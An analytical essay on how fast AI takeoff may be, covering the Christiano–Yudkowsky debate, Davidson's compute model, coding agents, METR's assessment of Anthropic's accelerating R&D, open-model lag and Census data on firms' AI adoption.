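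This reply protects the forecast about output but weakens the argument from diffusion. If a few companies account for most of the growth, world output could double in four years while most hospitals, ministries and smaller firms have no comparable AI of their own. A tool can also reach a very large number of people and barely affect measured output. Yudkowsky noted that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product to customers. Christiano guessed that by 2024 excellent machine translation would bring in only tens of millions of dollars a year, because Google would give most of it away.

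Christiano also conceded that an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. Those abilities would have built up unused, so their effects would arrive together.

### What would count against each of them

Christiano said that a big AI application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever idea in a field where few people were working. The strength of the challenge would depend on how valuable the application was and how few people were working in the field. Close to the arrival of world-changing AI, a single clear example would be enough. He also said he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always prevented AI from doubling the speed of AI research. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion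 over the field's entire history to $1 trillion in one year, because competitors would have had little time to fill the gaps.

Yudkowsky agreed that 10% world growth in a year would look like the start of what Christiano had predicted, provided that widespread AI had clearly caused it and it was not a rebound from a pandemic year. But he did not accept that it would refute him, because under his model weaker AI could spread that far before a more general system appeared. When he asked what evidence would support his own view before the end of the world, neither of them came up with much.

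EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, was an early test case. Yudkowsky, who supposed that it had improved efficiency tenfold or even a hundredfold, suggested that this falsified Christiano's view of current AI if the reports were true. An outside estimate then put the improvement at about fourfold over two years, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was a standard rate for software and did not challenge Christiano's view. He later granted Christiano "a Bayes point", a small amount of evidence in his favour. Both accepted that the true size of the improvement was still uncertain. The game scores had little commercial value, so the case tested Christiano's general expectation of steady progress more than his forecast about the economy.

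Christiano made a more relevant prediction about Codex, OpenAI's programming model. He thought its value might quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved so much within two years that programmers everywhere adopted it. Steady growth would therefore support Christiano's view and a sudden jump in income would count against it, but hardly any result could count strongly against Yudkowsky's.

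Christiano put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that his test would be met, down about 4% after the debate. The two men had agreed on only one bet, about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has little bearing on how fast an economy adopts AI.

### Davidson's model

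Tom Davidson quantified the gradual story in 2023, while working for Open Philanthropy. He first estimated the computing needed to train a human-level AI using the algorithms of 2020. His median was 10^36 FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In his model, better algorithms reduce this requirement each year, while cheaper hardware and larger budgets increase the computing that a developer can put into one training run. Human-level AI becomes possible when the available computing meets the falling requirement.

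Two other features of Davidson's calculation connect it to Christiano's argument. Davidson used economists' models of research to estimate how extra spending speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. He also assumed that weaker AI does part of that research, so each advance helps speed up the next.

Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do 100% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess was that the latter would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That increase would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, four years if it grew tenfold, and two if it grew a hundredfold. Davidson expected growth in this period to exceed fivefold a year and thought it could reach a hundredfold.

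Part of that speed comes from AI helping with AI research. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, Davidson expected it to be automating at least 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research about 1.3 times as fast. A more aggressive guess was 40% of the tasks and about 1.8 times the speed. The speed-up grows as AI takes on more of the work. In his simulations, this help shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

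His probabilities, on the condition that human-level AI arrives by 2100, depend heavily on the training requirement.

| Length of takeoff | Whole economy, median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Whole economy, median requirement about 10^31 FLOP | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
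| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

A lower requirement shortens takeoff partly because developers reach it sooner, when they can still expand quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training and hardware is further from its physical limits. The times in the last column are longer because they are measured from an earlier point, when AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson expected AI to reach that point before it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

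Davidson made these estimates in 2023 and described them as very much in flux and not robust. The 10,000-fold gap is especially hard to check. He thought it might be much smaller, since human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. It might also be larger, because computers can be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, and could automate the easiest fifth of the economy long before the rest. But contrary to a common reading of Christiano, takeoff in this model can be fast without any sudden jump in AI progress. Even without such a jump, Davidson gave a takeoff of less than one year a probability of about 15%. Weaker AI would still come first in that case, but users might have only months to adopt it.

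### Able to do a task, or used for it

Davidson's milestones describe what AI could readily do, whether or not anyone uses it. By that measure, he expected AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years. He guessed that actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided that developers could keep the AI working as intended. New technologies such as computers and the internet typically took decades to affect growth noticeably. Workers and organisations that AI threatened to replace would try to block it, and many people would be reluctant to hand important decisions even to a system with a good safety record.

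Weaker tools are also hard to adopt quickly. The tasks in a job usually depend on one another, so a firm that wants AI to do a fifth of them has to reorganise the work, which normally takes years or decades. If human-level AI is only three years away, many firms won't finish reorganising before a system arrives that can do the whole job. This makes weaker tools less useful in practice than their abilities suggest, and it supports Yudkowsky's doubts about output even if the technology improves without a sudden leap.

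Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, roughly a tenth of the total at the time. Spread over four years, that would raise annual growth by two to three percentage points. Christiano's test requires output to double in four years, or grow 19% a year, which only much more capable AI in wide use could produce. Davidson thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year before some system became able to disempower humanity. He equated $3 trillion with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, but expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them by that stage.

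Davidson expected the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to be much smaller within AI research, because developers there face less regulation and can put a new model to work themselves. He thought that even a company that kept its best system for its own research would probably still make the easiest outside sales, to earn money and attract investment, and that other developers might specialise in serving the rest of the economy.

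## Programming assistants in the hands of AI developers

Davidson expected AI developers to use new models before anyone else, and they have done this most in programming. HungryHobo's remark has largely held up there, since AI developers and ordinary programmers already have strong programming tools. A near-human AI would add less the more those tools already speed up the work.

### From finishing lines to working alone

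GitHub Copilot, the first assistant to sell widely, ran on OpenAI's Codex model. GitHub released a trial version in June 2021 and began selling the product to the public in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. From late 2022, programmers could also describe a problem to a chatbot, copy its answer into their program, run it and report any errors back.

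In 2025 the tools became agents, able to carry out a series of steps by themselves. A programming agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the result and tries to correct its own mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a preview of an agent called Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. OpenAI released a competing agent the same month, reusing the name Codex.

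Agents then became able to work alone for longer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, measures this by finding the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Someone also needs to check the model's work on tasks that it fails half the time.

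Anyone with a subscription could use all these kinds of tools, so HungryHobo was right about where better software would appear early. The market also grew faster than Christiano had guessed. If Codex had earned $10 million in 2021 and its revenue had doubled every year, it would have earned $160 million in 2025. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) notes that by November 2025 investors valued Cursor, a three-year-old company that sells an AI programming tool, at $29 billion. Cursor uses models from several companies, and its valuation reflects expected future income, but a valuation that large would make little sense in a market as small as the one Christiano had in mind.

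Newman also described programmers who use these agents to build better tools for themselves. The entrepreneur Jesse Vincent wrote a toolkit called Superpowers that takes Claude through a fixed routine of asking questions about the task, proposing a design, writing a plan, checking the plan against the design and carrying it out a few steps at a time. One of the first skills Vincent added was for creating new skills. When he wants a new one, the toolkit first confirms that Claude fails a sample task without it, then installs the skill and checks that Claude succeeds. A team at Microsoft works in a similar way with a toolkit called Amplifier, many of whose tools exist to improve Amplifier.

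These teams have built what Hanson called an aiding cycle without working for a company that trains frontier models. Newman doubted that the gains would continue without limit. The projects were small and new, the people were exceptional, and they chose work that suited their tools. Some teams spent thousands of dollars a day on AI. Their cycle also improves only the instructions and programs around the model, while the model itself stays the same until its maker replaces it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the model is a protected level for them, though not for its maker. Newman thought the larger effects would come if AI developers adopted the same style of work, but the few reports he had heard by then suggested that they had not.

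### How much of the code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later reported 50%, then 75%. Anthropic measures Claude's share of the code that its staff add to the company's shared programs. It put that share at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, when it first offered Claude Code to the public.

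Each company calculated its own figure, and their methods differed slightly. Neither figure measures how much of the thinking the AI did. A line counts the same whether an assistant completed it after a programmer decided what it should do or an agent planned and tested it alone. A rise from 50% to 75% could therefore mean that agents took over whole tasks, or that programmers accepted more suggestions.

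In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed roughly constant through the company's first four years. It started to climb in 2025, when Claude began running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

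In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. The index sorts the work by how much of it Claude does. At the level Anthropic calls "leads", Claude carries the work forward and people supervise. Anthropic estimated that this level covered under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The index is more relevant to the argument than a count of lines of code because it covers research as well as programming. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and work that Claude leads may still wait for a person to choose the goal or approve the result.

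### What programmers gained

A controlled trial is a better test of whether the tools save time. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, an article on the trial, the 16 developers listed real tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers recorded their screens as they worked, and most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

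The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. On the tasks where they could use it, they took 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The trial was small, and its participants had the least to gain from an assistant because they knew their projects well. It also used tools from just before agents went on general sale. METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. By then many developers were refusing to take part or holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low. The refusals make the size of the gain hard to measure, but they are fairly good evidence that programmers had come to rely on the tools.

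Saving time on a task does not guarantee that users get more software. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases, the versions that developers publish for users, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works, and users have limited time for new software.

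Some of the extra work is work nobody would have done before. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people in depth and studied how staff used Claude Code. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work staff did with Claude was tasks they would otherwise have left undone. Such tasks can be useful, but if they were not worth a person's time before, they are probably worth less on average than the rest. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reported that staff could fully hand over up to 20% of their work, most of it tedious.

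Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. He labelled the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

A simple model shows how such an argument can work. Suppose research output depends on code and other work, and multiplying the code by 8 multiplies output by 8^a, where a is the weight of coding in the job. Output then rises to 1.5 times its old level if a is one-fifth, 2 times if a is one-third, and 2.8 times if a is one-half. This assumes that every extra line is worth as much as the old code, which Anthropic's own warning about quality and the survey's 27% both give reason to doubt. If half of the extra code is worth as much as the old code and the rest is worth nothing,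 the effective increase in code is 4.5 times rather than 8, and output rises to about 1.7 times its old level when a is one-third.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The important quantity for takeoff is how fast the models themselves improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again reported no sustained doubling of its pace. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

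METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on training, computing power and staff numbers, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not try those models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

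The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace, relative to its earlier pace | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, card for the model Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, card for the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
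| METR, benchmark index including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

Anthropic's and METR's statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was denying that it had established a doubling, while METR was giving its best guess, with a range wide enough to include Anthropic's position. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August report was already just below two, and that the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the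 public than "less than two".

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the rise from the 1.7 in the Haiku card to METR's use of data on newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. The additional models made a lasting change of pace more plausible, because a few high scores could come from a single jump.

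Anthropic's and METR's figures also measure somewhat different things. The August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's doubling is the total change in the pace of progress, whatever the cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.8, so METR's doubling and Anthropic's "not yet" could both be correct.

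The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had suggested that an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores might instead have come from the company catching up with its rivals or from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

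The 1.4 for all developers suggests that something like this may have happened. METR offered two possible explanations, either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of an earlier, wider acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A better training method can speed up progress even if AI did not help discover it.

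Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal polls in October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. Its first trial had shown that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because it had a small sample and poor framing. A researcher can also work much faster without getting results from a training run any sooner.

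The evidence therefore gets weaker as the claimed gain gets larger. Staff report a 12-fold gain, merged code has risen 8-fold, and the models improve about twice as fast. Even the twofold figure covers only tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR was unsure how far the improvement extends to work that is harder to specify, which probably includes deciding which research to do.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

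His second reason matters for the argument from diffusion. Anthropic sells Claude Code to anyone but keeps secret what it has learned about using AI to improve AI. HungryHobo's remark therefore applies to the products, but less well to the methods that seem to matter most for takeoff.

### What a new system would add

A new system speeds up its owner's research less if the owner already has good tools, which is the reasoning behind HungryHobo's remark. If a developer's tools already make its research 3 times as fast, and a new system would make it 4 times as fast, the new system multiplies its current speed by 4/3, or about 1.33. The same system would multiply the speed of a developer without tools by 4.

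Using the rough figure of 1.8 for Anthropic, a system that made research 4 times as fast would add a factor of 2.2. The true factor is probably lower, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, between March 2024 and October 2025, when staff already used assistants. The full speed-up over working without AI should therefore be more than 1.8. The 1.8 figure equals the more aggressive of Davidson's two guesses for the speed-up when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Anthropic's research may therefore be at about the point where his model starts takeoff, or a little past it, though he was estimating the speed of research and METR measured benchmark scores.

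The example of 3 and 4 assumes that a new system is only slightly better than the tools before it. But a slightly better system can produce a much larger gain if it removes the last part of the work that people do. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time without AI, and AI can do a share f of it 20 times as fast. People still need 1 − f for their part, and the AI needs f/20. The total speed-up is

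1 / (1 − f + f/20).

| Share of the work done by AI (f) | Total speed-up | Factor added by the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 2.9 |

In each row, AI does another tenth of the original work. The early steps increase speed by 20% or 30%, and the last one nearly triples it. When AI does nine-tenths of the work, the remaining tenth takes up 69% of the total time because people still do it at the old speed, so automating it removes most of the delay. Equal steps in automation can therefore end in a large jump in speed, even for a developer that has had good tools throughout.

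The jump also depends on how fast the AI is. If it works s times as fast as people, going from automating a share f of the work to automating all of it multiplies the developer's speed by s(1 − f) + f. With f at 0.9, that is 2.9 for an AI 20 times as fast as people and 10.9 for one 100 times as fast. Tomasik thought that the speed of digital minds was among the best arguments for a rapid takeoff. Good tools only partly counter that argument, but they make the last step much smaller than it would be for a developer without them, whose speed would jump 20-fold or 100-fold.

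On the same assumptions, a developer would get a speed-up of 1.8 if AI did 47% of the work 20 times as fast. Full automation would then multiply its speed by a further 11. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because nobody has measured f at Anthropic. The 26% of research that Claude "leads" is not f, since Claude also helps with much of the rest, and its speed on the work it leads is unknown. But the example shows that a developer can already be much faster than before and still have most of the speed-up ahead of it.

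How sudden that would be depends on how long the last part takes to automate. The speed-up is 10 when f reaches 0.95 and 17 at 0.99. If f takes several years to go from 0.9 to 1, the speed-up rises from 6.9 to 20 over those years, and people have some time to adapt. If one new model can do everything that remains, the speed-up jumps to 20 when that model comes into use.

The last part of the work may well be the hardest to hand over. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Similarly, on a smaller scale, the agents used by Newman's programmers could catch obvious errors in their own work, but he did not expect them to reliably notice subtle errors or failures of judgement. Todd nevertheless extrapolated Anthropic's figures to near-full automation by the end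 of 2027, in a post that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six months of data are a weak basis for that, especially if the first quarter of the work was also the easiest to hand over.

Companies will have a strong reason to automate the last part of AI research that people still do, because those people will be holding up everything else. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of the research, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor expected companies to try to remove the human bottleneck "by all means". Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to be interviewed, so they may take the idea more seriously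 than their colleagues do.

Some delays come from computers, however. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for a training run. If a tenth of the original time is spent waiting for computers, AI that does everything else 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 6.9 times as fast. Even a more intelligent AI couldn't make it more than 10 times as fast without shortening the wait. METR saw no evidence that limits on computing, data or new ideas would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such limits several times and was not confident. A company can also add a delay on purpose, as Anthropic did in November 2026 with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

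The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers with fast assistants change what they do. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. If experiments that are quick to program can replace some of the careful judgement that AI lacks, a developer may get part of the final gain before AI can do the last tenth of the work. The last step would then be smaller than the table suggests.

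## How far the tools have reached other firms and rivals

Companies that train frontier models can use them as soon as they work. Everyone else has to wait until somebody offers a comparable tool, then fit it into their own work. In 2026 that wait was a matter of months, but fitting the tools into ordinary work was taking years.

### The distance between developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index support this. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6, and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April. Each score's uncertainty range includes the other three scores. If one of these companies had refused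 to sell its model, customers could have bought something similar from a competitor by the spring.

The index has to compare models that took different tests. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and predicts the model's score as

expected score = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once, so a model can get a rating from hard benchmarks even if nobody ran it on the easy ones. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150. A gap of 8 points therefore means something only in comparison with other gaps.

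Open-weight models matter most for availability because anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't withdraw them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points. For instance, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

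Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar lag in computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On simulated attacks with many steps, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

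The firm SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, also found that rivals are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided recent history into eras of early chatbots, reasoning models and agents, and timed how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and just under five to match Opus 4.5, and the team concluded that the time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the team acknowledged that their choice of models and benchmarks was partly a matter of taste. By the time an open model matches the first model of an era, the leaders have released better ones.

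Their explanation is close to Hanson's point about leaks. When a leading company sells an advance, rivals work out what it did and copy it, sometimes by training on its model's answers. Customers use the copies. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, about twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled in late March.

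### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often public, so a developer can create thousands of similar exercises and train on them. This raises the score more than it improves the model's other work. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 might score above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but that SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this preference partly to the better software Anthropic had built around the model, and largely to benchmarks being a poor guide to real work.

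The gap tends to be larger on long tasks. One of AISI's simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, came within five months of the leaders on short tasks, but on this attack it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier, which was not among the best at security work even when it was new. Long tasks require an agent to notice its mistakes and recover from them, which short problems hardly test. But this comparison uses few simulations, and a model may have stalled because it lacked one particular skill.

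A rival that matches last winter's models may not match this spring's. AISI warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test in which AISI and its American counterpart used 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American models, and it could not complete the hardest stages.

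The dates also matter, because these lags run from one release to another and the leader has its model before then. The lag between working models is

gap between releases + leader's release lag − follower's release lag.

Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Mythos, they calculate a delay of only 114 days before the release of Fable, even if training ended as early as mid-February. If a leader waits 114 days after training to release its model, a follower waits 30, and the releases are four months apart, the follower is almost seven months behind. They reply that such delays are not new, so they can't explain why open models now catch up sooner. That supports the claim that the lag is shrinking, but the true lag is still longer than the published one, and longer again when a developer never releases its best model.

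However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did little to get the best out of them. The open models were also much cheaper to use. A long attack simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A firm that wants to sort its invoices may prefer the cheap model even if it is half a year old.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

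A lag in months says how old the follower's technology is. How much weaker it is depends on what the leader achieved in those months. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every D months, so that the leader's level at time t is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D).

A follower that is L months behind has the level the leader had L months ago, C₀ × 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

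advantage = 2^(L/D).

| Doubling time (D) | 2 months behind | 4 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 | 256 |

When capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as its follower. The same lead makes it 16 times as capable if the doubling time falls to one month, and the follower would have to cut its lag to one month to keep the ratio at 2. The ratio can grow even if the follower halves its lag. If the follower goes from eight months behind to four while the doubling time falls from four months to one, the leader goes from 4 times as capable to 16 times.

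The formula needs a measure for which doubling makes sense, such as METR's task length. That length rose from under four minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years, doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, a developer four months behind the leader would handle tasks a little over half as long. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that finding came from a benchmark index and doesn't translate directly into task lengths. If the doubling time did halve, the advantage at a given lag would be squared, so a factor of 2 would become a factor of 4.

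Epoch AI's results suggest that the lag in months and the gap in points can differ as measures of how far behind a model is. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Open models trail closed ones by 8 points on average, but by only four months. These averages could both be right if closed models made large jumps in 2026, because a jump immediately widens the gap in points without immediately changing the lag in months.

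A leader whose AI could handle tasks 16 times as long as a follower's would not be 16 times as powerful, because some jobs have a natural limit. Once a tool can find every serious flaw in a program, a better tool can find no more, so a defender who gets the older tool can still find the same flaws, though later. The gap matters more in open-ended competition, and improving AI is probably the most important example.

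### Counting the firms that use AI

The best long record of AI adoption by firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% by late 2025.

Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use jumped to about 18% because the new question also counted uses such as a bakery writing advertisements with a chatbot, not because firms suddenly rushed to adopt AI. The jump suggests that many firms used AI only for supporting tasks.

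Under the wider question, adoption has grown slowly and fairly steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's analysis of the Census figures, gives these shares for all American businesses with employees:

| Two weeks ending | Businesses that used AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 8 March 2026 | 18.9% |
| 28 June 2026 | 21.7% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
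| 18 October 2026, after a second change of wording | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The second change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name confused them, but the small fall in October is weak evidence that adoption had stalled.

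The share of American businesses using some AI rose by 7.3 percentage points between November 2025 and early October 2026. At that rate, it would reach half in the autumn of 2029, about seven years after ChatGPT appeared. This straight-line forecast is crude, since new technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Large firms are also much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The pattern is the same abroad. According to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses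 and generations* (2026), the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of those with 250 or more.

This helps the argument from diffusion somewhat, because society's ability to cope with human-level AI depends more on banks, power companies and ministries than on small shops. But large organisations have more rules to satisfy and more existing systems to connect, so one that reports using AI may only be running a trial in a single department.

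### Using AI and depending on it

The Census Bureau counts a firm as using AI if it has done so at least once in two weeks. A firm depends on AI if its work would stop or get noticeably worse without it. METR saw something close to dependence among programmers, many of whom declined to join a trial that made them work without AI. Surveys of other firms find widespread use but much less dependence.

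*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. An October revision covered almost 9,000 in seven countries, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had been through its training programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also surveyed small firms, and Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* summarises the results.

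| Survey | Firms that use AI | Signs of how much it matters to them |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, March version | 69% | Nine in ten executives saw no effect on jobs or productivity over three years |
| October revision, as given by 24 Chasa | 78% | Executives credited AI with raising annual productivity growth by 0.2% |
| Goldman Sachs, as given by The Tribune | 86% | 15% had fully built it into their core operations |
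| Chamber of Commerce, as given by Texas Border Business | 66% | 78% of users said limits on access would slow their growth |

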